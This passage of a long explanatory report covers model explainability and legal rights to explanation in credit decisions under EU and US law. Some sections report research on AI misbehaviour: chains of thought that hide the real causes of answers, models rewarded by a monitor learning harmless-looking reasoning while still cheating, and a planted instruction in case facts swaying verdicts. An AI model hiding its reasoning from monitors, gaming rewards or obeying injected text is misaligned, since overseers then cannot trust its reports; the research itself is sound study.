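$$\max_{g_c(x)\, \le\, m_c\, \le\, 1} \; D\Big(f(x \mid W),\; f\big(x \,\big|\, \textstyle\sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}\big)\Big)$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the estimated importance of piece $c$ for input $x$, from 0 to 1, and $D$ measures how much the model's output changes. The test can shrink a piece with importance 0 by any amount but must leave a piece with importance 1 whole. Training chooses the pieces so that this maximum is small and few pieces are important for any one input. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary alters the model instead of the input.

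A weaker test would remove all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an explanation could omit them and still pass the weaker test. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so an explanation must include both to pass the stricter test.

The stricter test also rules out fake explanations. For every training text, someone could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text when all the other pieces are removed. These pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. They would pass the weaker test but fail the stricter one, because leaving in some of the other pieces would change the output.

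Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Shrinking unimportant pieces at random raised the model's prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84. They also rewrote one piece by hand and changed which emoticons the model predicted, which is some evidence that the pieces work as described.

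The decomposition did much worse when they searched harder for damaging combinations. An output change of 0 means no difference.

| Steps of search | Change in output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

As with defences that withstand only weak attacks, a decomposition can look faithful until someone tries a stronger test. But Bushnaq and colleagues also worry that a test can be too strict. Unused parts of a network produce a little random interference, and a thorough search can find combinations of these parts whose interference adds up enough to change the output. A test that allowed no such failures would reject short explanations that are accurate in almost every situation. They have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest requiring a decomposition to withstand the removals that people might actually make when they study or edit the model.

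This kind of robustness is a property of the explanation. A model that is easy to fool could still have a decomposition that passes the test, since the test never changes the input.

### Reasons that the model writes

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for treating this text as a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the text must disclose every critical cause of the answer. The steps should also be logically sound, although Barez and colleagues relax this condition because a model may reason badly.

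They review experiments in which chains of thought fail these conditions. Yanda Chen and colleagues added a suggested answer to the prompt, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined ordinary addition with a memorised pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

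Barez and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer, the usual design for language models, does many calculations in parallel, while a written explanation gives one step at a time. The model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning about the square root of 144, it can still answer 12 from memory.

Zaman and Srivastava caution, however, that tests with planted suggestions can overstate the problem. On hard tasks, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to find the answer, in which case the text is part of the computation. An incomplete explanation can also be useful, which fits the earlier finding that models' explanations of their own answers help others predict what the models will do. The percentages for planted suggestions come from models released by early 2025, and newer models may behave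 differently.

Training a model to write more plausible explanations may make them less faithful. Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor rated harmless, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating on their tasks.

Many researchers nonetheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on the subject, the latest from June 2025. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, but 13 papers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

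### Swapping the law behind a verdict

To meet a legal duty to explain a decision, an organisation might offer a written reason that cites a rule. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the rule it cites. They gave seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the facts of a case and asked, for example, whether Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, had been violated. They then asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture, using the same facts. Other tasks used the subject areas of US Supreme Court cases and the clauses of confidentiality agreements. Most of the tests used 30 cases per model.

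The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, partly because the prompt told them to name one. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the authority was replaced. It gives the lowest and highest figures among five general-purpose models, plus a legal model for the contracts. In the last column, the substitute was a made-up authority with no legal standing.

| Task | All cases | Cases where the correct answers differ | Made-up authority |
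|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% | 10.0–51.7% |
| US Supreme Court | 30.0–60.0% | 33.3–66.7% | 26.7–43.3% |
| Contracts | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% | not tested |

The first column is hard to interpret, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The second is more informative, since a model that always applied the law correctly would change its verdict every time. But a model that uses the authority and sometimes gets the law wrong would change its verdict less often, because it does so only when it gets both questions right or both wrong. If it answers 80% of the questions correctly and its errors are independent, that happens in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases.

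By this standard, models that answered 58% to 77% of the contract questions correctly should change their verdicts in about 51% to 64% of cases, which is close to what Sadhu and colleagues found. On the human rights and Supreme Court cases, however, all five models changed their verdicts less often than their accuracy would predict. This suggests that they partly ignored the authority, although with 30 cases per model the evidence for any one model is weak.

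Even when a verdict changes, the law may not be the reason. On the human rights cases, two of the five models changed their verdicts more often for the made-up authority than for the real substitute. Rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues accept that their design does not fully separate a response to the law from a response to a different prompt.

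In a fourth task, models chose which of five legal holdings matched an excerpt from a US court decision. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed the choice in at most 21.7% of cases, and never did for one model. This does not show that the models ignored the law, because the rest of the excerpt may contain everything needed to choose correctly.

The researchers also hid an instruction in the facts of the human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. These figures overstate the instruction's effect, because half of the cases involved a real violation, which the models would often have found anyway. The instruction changed the models' original verdicts in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. A model can therefore cite the correct article even when its verdict depends on a planted instruction.

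### Building the explanation into the model

Instead of explaining a finished model, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train a model so that certain explanations are valid from the start. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, its internal representation passes through a layer of labelled concepts. The score for each possible next token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder:

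$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

For instance, if a token's score is 6, "sports" might contribute 4, "money" 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. Because the contributions add up exactly to the total, we can predict that removing the contribution of "sports" will lower the score to 2.

Steerling-8B's training also makes removal tests more reliable. The model learned by filling in hidden tokens, so blanks are less likely to disrupt it than they are to disrupt an ordinary text classifier. The effect of hiding a word is therefore better evidence of how much the word mattered.

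Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the concept layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Their measures of interpretability improved as the models got larger. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results make it harder to argue that interpretability must greatly reduce performance.

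The guarantee is narrower than for a short decision tree, because a large network that nobody can read still determines how active each concept is. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a reader would not learn that gender had affected the output.

Their definition of an interpretable model requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the input or a concept. It does not require explanations to be stable or outputs to resist attack. They point out that gradients meet the prediction requirement only if the model is nearly linear over the change in question, or responds little to changes that take an input away from realistic data. Robust image networks tend to have the second property, but standard language model training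 does nothing to encourage either.

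## What does the law require when it demands an explanation?

A European lender that turns Anna down could owe her an explanation under the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. Each applies under different conditions and requires different information. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require the lender to give its main reasons for the refusal. None of these laws mentions saliency maps, SHAP or any other method, so lenders have to work out which kind of explanation is enough.

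| Provision | Who explains to whom | When | What | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the decision or the decisive score, to the person affected | On request, if the decision is solely automated and has serious effects | The logic involved and the consequences | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | On request, if the credit check involved automated processing | The credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
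| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | When supplying a high-risk system | How to interpret and use the output | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | On request, after a harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to applicant | After any refusal, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | In force since the 1970s |

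### The old dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person explicitly consents and decisions necessary for a contract. An organisation that relies on either exception must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

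Article 15(1)(h) also requires the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process someone's data, to give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, as well as its significance and likely consequences for them. The controller must provide this information on request, normally within a month.

The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's introduction. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but are not binding. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gives people no right to the reasons for an individual decision. They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting such a right in the binding text but left it in the recital. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about the logic to describe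 what an organisation must disclose when it collects data, before there is any decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

The dispute makes little practical difference when the model is readable. If the lender tells Anna that her score is the lower of her income and savings points, and that approval requires a score of 2, she can work out why she was refused. If the lender uses a deep network, she would learn nothing about her own case from a general description such as "we use a neural network trained on past loans".

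### When someone else computes the score

Many lenders do not compute the score themselves. In Germany they often buy it from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers?* describes the case that reached the EU's Court of Justice. A lender refused a customer a loan because her SCHUFA score was too low. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score but gave only general information about how it was calculated.

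SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. But the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the number. On SCHUFA's view, then, SCHUFA owed no explanation, and the bank might owe one that it could not give.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which has the information. But whether the agency has this duty depends on how much weight the lender gave the score, which a refused applicant cannot see.

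### What an explanation must contain

In a dispute over a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, describes how an Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her by automated means. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least to justify why it could not. The court enforcing that finding was unsure exactly what the agency had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, the customer's credit score was good. Telling her the score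 would therefore have made the refusal harder to understand.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. This largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of the broader reading. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. She needs this information to challenge the decision.

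The word "actually" matters because it requires faithfulness. A plausible letter blaming Anna's debts, which the model never uses, would fail.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still fall short of what the law requires. The Court ruled that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Thomas Helbing, a lawyer who has summarised the judgment, notes that a full description of every step would not be enough either. The weights of a deep network are the most complete account of its procedure, but an applicant could learn nothing useful from them.

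The Court suggested that one way to meet the standard is to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed, partly with the GDPR in mind. For example, Anna's lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with one more income point.

It is only a suggestion, though, and that sentence may not be enough by itself because it leaves out her savings, which the model also used. The Court wants people to understand which data went into the decision, so a safer letter would list both inputs, say that the lower one counts, and then give the counterfactual.

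Credit agencies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court did not reject this concern, but it did not let the agencies decide what to withhold. A controller that considers information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and determines how much the person may see. National law may not exclude the right of access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act as the provision that violated this requirement.

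### Germany's four SCHUFA judgments

In September 2026, Janal wrote in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts had kept reaching the same results after these rulings, using new arguments to justify them.

The OLG Nürnberg, in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), held that the consumer must prove that an automated decision took place. The appeal court did not expect the credit agency to help, reasoning that the agency has no more insight into its customers' decisions than the consumer does. It also considered whether the service was unavailable on the market even on much worse terms. It is doubtful that a €10 phone contract would have met that test.

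Four other cases reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the data it held on them and the scores it had sent to companies in the past twelve months. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the letters gave each score's date, its rating level, the probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the amount of credit in use, the length of the credit history, and general data such as date of birth and number of addresses. SCHUFA calculates the probabilities by comparing a person with groups of people who had similar data in the past.

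The claimants wanted to know how the method worked. The regional courts dismissed their claims, but in October 2025 the appeal court in Dresden partly agreed with the claimants and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court set aside those orders and sent the cases back to Dresden.

SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, yet the court's written reasons favour consumers on several points. SCHUFA does not have to explain every score, but it must explain one that was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a company's refusal to sign a contract. The consumer still has to prove this, but the court made the proof much easier. The consumer need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company decided against the consumer shortly afterwards (Nicolas, 2026, *SCHUFA-Urteil*). The court then presumes that the score was decisive. According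 to Rijo, the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much from consumers.

Once the duty applies, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings. The 2023 letters would not have been enough, because their tables listed the ratings but someone with a poor rating for credit activity and a good one for payment history could not tell which had mattered more. SCHUFA also cannot refuse by asserting in general terms that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm.

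The court in Dresden must now examine each score and determine whether it contributed to a decision that seriously affected the claimant. It must also decide how detailed the explanation has to be, since the Federal Court specified only what must be explained. The claimants have to rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague. Bergmann (2026) adds in *SCHUFA-Score* that nobody has yet decided who pays the claimants' lawyers.

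The claimants may get no further information about their base scores, which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The Federal Court questioned whether the right to an explanation covers these scores, since a company cannot base a refusal on a score it never receives.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), welcomes the easing of proof but objects that people can learn how their score works only after it has harmed them. Someone who has yet to apply for a mortgage has no legal claim to find out whether SCHUFA rates her fairly. The text of the GDPR partly supports both sides. Article 15(1)(h) ties the duty to explain to decisions under Article 22, which is the Federal Court's starting point, but it requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a broader duty. People can still request a copy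 of their data at any time, which will reveal an incorrect entry but not how it affected their score.

The requirement to explain weights is easier to meet for some models than for others. In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score built on twelve published criteria. Bergmann reports that an existing mortgage, for example, can be worth up to 55 points. These points are the weights, and anyone can add them up. Anna's lender would find it harder to comply because integrated gradients and SHAP give her income different weights. The lender would also have to state how it calculated them, and a counterfactual might serve Anna better.

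The judgments will stay relevant for a while even for SCHUFA's old method, which it plans to phase out by the end of 2028.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

A German borrower whose credit application failed this month may not need to prove anything about SCHUFA, because Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit gives her a claim against the lender itself. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages. An ordinary phone contract is not credit under the directive, so the Austrian customer would still have had to rely on the GDPR.

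Under Article 18(8), a consumer can demand human intervention if the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and, where relevant, inform her that the assessment used automated processing and how to contest the result.

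This right applies more widely than the one in the GDPR. An assessment can involve automated processing even if a loan officer reviews the score and the file and then makes her own decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a lender could argue that such a decision was not solely automated. The right also does not depend on a refusal, so a borrower who got her loan can ask for an explanation too.

A lender that bought the score from an agency has to explain the logic of a calculation it has never seen. The SCHUFA case raised the same problem from the agency's side, because one company calculated the score and another used it. Lenders will presumably have to secure the information they need through their contracts with the agencies.

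It is not settled how much detail the directive requires. The word "logic" also appears in the GDPR, so courts may well apply the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but the directive requires an explanation of the whole assessment, including anything a human contributed. Directives also take effect through national law, so the details can differ between countries. In Germany, a new provision on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on the same day.

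### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives as one reason for it that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a given output. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including scoring people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and grading exams. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, forms a separate high-risk group.

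Article 13 requires the provider of a system, for instance a company that sells credit-scoring software, to design it so that the deployer, here the lender, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, known limitations, and levels of accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 regulates. They must describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A provider could therefore argue that this last requirement does not apply because its system has no such capability, but it would still have to make the output interpretable.

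Article 13 gives Anna nothing directly, but it helps her because the lender can hardly explain the system to her without an explanation from its supplier.

Article 86 of the Act covers people like her. It applies if a deployer bases a decision on a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

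As in the Consumer Credit Directive, an explanation may be required even when a human made the final decision. But the required explanation is less detailed than it first appears. Suppose a loan officer refuses Anna after looking at her score and her employment history. The lender could describe the system's role by saying that the software produced a score, that hers was below the usual threshold, and that the officer gave this more weight than her steady job. This explanation could be true and useful without telling her why the score was low. The courts will have to decide whether the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for the score.

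Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so a solely automated refusal falls mainly under the GDPR, and many loan refusals will now fall under the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 will matter more for decisions where a human relies on a score but no special rule exists, such as hiring or university admissions. It does not cover regulated products, so a patient whose doctor uses an AI medical device has no claim under it unless the use also appears in Annex III.

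### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the first date moved by 16 months and the second by 12. Providers of credit-scoring systems therefore have until 2 December 2027 to comply with Article 13, and makers of regulated products until 2 August 2028.

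The postponed obligations are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore appears to have kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which would mean it already applies.

If an applicant relied on Article 86 today, the lender would probably object. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them, in Chapter III, has been postponed until December 2027. The lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read now. Her argument fits the wording better, but the lender's fits the purpose of the postponement, which was to give companies more time.

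Even if she won, two other rules would limit what she gained. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case is also among the postponed obligations, so many applicants will not know there is a system to ask about. Before the end of 2027, a refused borrower is therefore better off invoking the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

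### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The same applies to other adverse actions, such as closing an account. These rules apply whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so the applicant does not have to show that it was solely automated or that a score was decisive.

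The reasons must be specific and the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. Its official commentary adds that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The commentary also puts faithfulness above plausibility, since a lender must disclose that the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason even if she cannot see how it relates to her ability to repay.

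In other respects, US law requires less than the Court of Justice does. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short. Anna's notice could list only "income". She would learn which input to look at, but not that one more point would have got her the loan.

Unlike European law, the commentary discusses how to choose the reasons. For credit scores, it accepts two methods and any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors where the applicant fell furthest short.

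The two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 20 for savings. Applicants who only just passed averaged 30 and 35, so compared with them she falls short by 20 on income and 15 on savings, and income is the main reason for her denial. All applicants averaged 25 and 45, so compared with them she falls short by 15 on income and 25 on savings, and savings is the main reason. A lender can list up to four reasons, so both would appear here, but with thirty factors the choice of method could determine which reasons the applicant is told. Regulation B allows either method. They disagree because they use different baselines, which is also why attribution methods disagree.

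Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. A deep network has no such points, so a lender has to obtain something comparable from a post-hoc method such as SHAP. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

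A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample form that many lenders copy their reasons from. If none of the reasons on the form is accurate, the lender has to write its own. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops must specify what kind of purchases counted against her, rather than just cite her "purchasing history".

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit agency's report to name the agency and disclose any credit score it relied on, along with the key factors that lowered the score. American applicants therefore get some information about an agency's score automatically in the refusal letter, whereas German consumers have to request it from SCHUFA and may have to go to court.

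In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, but the two circulars on reasons for refusal do not appear to have been among them. Even without the circulars, lenders would have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them.

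## Would a more robust model give a legally better explanation?

The GDPR, the AI Act and American credit law set out what an explanation must achieve, while the experiments on robust networks measured technical properties such as faithfulness and stability. Comparing the two requires deciding which properties each legal test calls for. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) does this for several areas of European law, using twelve properties from the technical literature and five of its own. The paper predates the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but most of the Court's wording has a counterpart in its list.

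The table matches the main legal tests to properties and shows how robust training seems to affect each. No court has adopted this matching.

| Legal test | Technical property | Effect of robust training |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure "actually applied" | Faithfulness | Helps some image explanations, unclear for text and tables |
| Concise and intelligible | Simplicity | Often helps, if the model relies on fewer features |
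| The same reasons for the same data | An explanation method without random results | None |
| Similar reasons for similar applicants | Explanation stability | Often helps, with no guarantee |
| How different data would have changed the result | Counterfactual explanation | More realistic changes, but larger ones |

Fresz and colleagues consider faithfulness essential and doubt that current post-hoc methods can guarantee it. As a stopgap, they suggest running several methods and checking whether they agree, though they concede that methods can agree and still be wrong. Robust training improves faithfulness only when it changes how the model responds to its inputs, as it did when networks stopped reacting to the irrelevant square in BlockMNIST. In the linear case, the more robust classifier's explanation was no more faithful. A lender therefore has to test the explanation itself to show that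 it describes the procedure "actually applied", because the model's robustness doesn't establish this.

The case for robust training is better on simplicity. An explanation should be complete but short enough to understand, and Fresz and colleagues suggest giving each person the most complex explanation they can follow. This is easier if the model uses fewer features. Suppose 30 features contribute equally to a credit refusal in the United States, where the official commentary discourages lenders from listing more than four reasons. Four reasons would cover 13% of the total contribution. If adversarial training left five features that mattered equally, four reasons would cover 80%. Adversarial training reduced the number of important features in one network that predicted whether students would pass a course, but there is little evidence from credit data.

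It is less clear whether the law requires similar reasons for similar applicants. On consistency, Fresz and colleagues say a right to explanation requires only that the same input always gets the same explanation, which LIME can fail to provide because it samples at random. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) derives a stricter standard from the legal need for truthful information, under which similar cases should get similar explanations unless there is a good reason for a difference.

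Bob's case offers such a reason, because a different input limits his score after the small change. If the lender smoothed his two explanations until they matched, it would misdescribe how its model treated him. The Court's word "actually" suggests that faithfulness should take priority over consistency between explanations, but no court has decided this.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also want explanations to be equally faithful for different groups of people. The experiments on robust networks did not measure this. Adversarial training can widen the differences in accuracy between classes, so a lender should at least check whether it also makes explanations less faithful for some groups than for others.

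Robust training can also do harm if it makes a wrong explanation more convincing. Under German company law, a director who relies on outside expertise must check whether the advice is plausible, and Fresz and colleagues argue that the same should apply to advice from a machine-learning model. They warn that people may rely more on a model when its explanation looks sensible, even if the explanation does not match the model. The students who rated saliency maps trusted those of robust networks far more, although faithfulness had barely improved, and a director could make the same mistake.

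### What the AI Act means by robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, although machine-learning researchers usually treat them as a robustness problem. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that legal robustness means resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise unintentionally, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks by outsiders. For example, diagnostic software needs legal robustness to handle slightly different images from a hospital's new X-ray machine, and cybersecurity to handle an image that someone has altered to hide a tumour.

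| Subject | Machine-learning term | Term in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct decisions | Accuracy | Accuracy, with the provider choosing suitable measures |
| Noise, faults and changed conditions | Non-adversarial robustness | Robustness |
| Adversarial examples | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity |
| Poisoned training data, theft of model information | Security and privacy | Cybersecurity |

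In 2019, the Commission's expert group included resistance to attack under "technical robustness", but the Commission separated the two in its first draft of the Act. A recital in the final Act still uses the older meaning. Nolte and colleagues offer their mapping as a simple guide, and courts could read the terms differently.

Between those two documents, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin (2020) wrote *From technical to policy solutions* for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. They treated robustness and explainability together as key elements of future regulation but proposed separate measures for each. Regulators would need methods for assessing a system's robustness in the context where people use it, while developers of sensitive systems would build in explainability from the start.

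The Act also deals with robustness and explainability separately. Article 15 creates no right to an explanation and does not require robust systems to explain their outputs better. The most direct connection is in Article 13, which requires the provider's instructions to state the system's levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A lender can learn from this information how well its scoring software resists attack, but not why the software gave Anna a low score.

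Article 15's cybersecurity requirement could improve explanations indirectly, because networks that resist adversarial changes have clearer saliency maps. This argument doesn't extend to the article's other requirements. The cybersecurity requirement covers the whole system, not just the model, so a provider may be able to meet some of it by adding software that rejects suspicious inputs. That would leave the model and its explanations unchanged.

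The required level of protection is also uncertain. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental faults but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, perhaps because providers have less control over outsiders. The Act allows some risk to remain and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Article 15 probably does not require adversarial training unless a standard specifically does.

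The Act requires less of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Nolte and colleagues point out that those with systemic risk must have adequate cybersecurity, but no article explicitly requires them to be robust to accidental faults. But if a lender's supplier builds a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring system, that system must meet Article 15.

Explanations can even weaken the security that Article 15 requires, which covers attacks that extract information about a model or its training data. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, warn that someone who collects enough counterfactuals may be able to reconstruct the model. Fresz and colleagues would like explanations to state how confident the model was, but note that these figures can help an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was in the training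 data. To comply with the cybersecurity rule, a provider may therefore have to limit how much it discloses.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on two image datasets and by far more on a third. A ten-point loss in lending would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 loan applicants. Even if each applicant received a better explanation, more explanations would be for wrong decisions.

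Article 15 does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up. Nolte and colleagues point to Article 9, under which providers are to seek an appropriate balance between the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider could cite Article 9 to defend a small loss of accuracy that made a system much harder to attack. The provider might also cite better explanations for the lender, since Article 13 is one of the requirements to be balanced. Better explanations for applicants are a weaker justification, because their right under Article 86 is not one of those requirements. Courts have not yet considered either argument.

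The way a provider measures robustness can hide a loss of accuracy. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on normal data with its accuracy on altered data and call the model more robust if the difference is smaller. Suppose 60% of a lender's applicants would default. A model that refuses everyone is 60% accurate, with or without an attack, so the difference is zero. A useful model might be 90% accurate normally and 75% accurate under attack. It is better in both situations, but the difference is 15 points, so it would count as less robust, and a standard based only on this difference would favour the model that refuses everyone.

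Nolte and colleagues conclude from the Act's documentation rules that providers should report accuracy for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used, as well as overall accuracy. A robustly trained model might be accurate enough on average but not for one of these groups.

Some researchers have found that making a model more robust reduces its accuracy, while others believe that better methods can achieve both robustness and accuracy. The robust model lost no accuracy on the large courses in the student data, so a lender cannot assume that it will lose as much as an image network did. It would have to train a standard and a robust model on its own data and compare them. A large loss could also cause legal trouble, because under recital 71 of the GDPR, organisations should minimise the risk of errors in automated decisions.

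### Equally good models with different reasons

Even an exact explanation depends on which model the lender chose. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained five kinds of model on each of 24 datasets from areas such as finance, healthcare and criminal justice. Four kinds combined many decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of the features. For test cases on which all five models made the same decision, the study ranked the features by SHAP score and compared the rankings for each pair of models.

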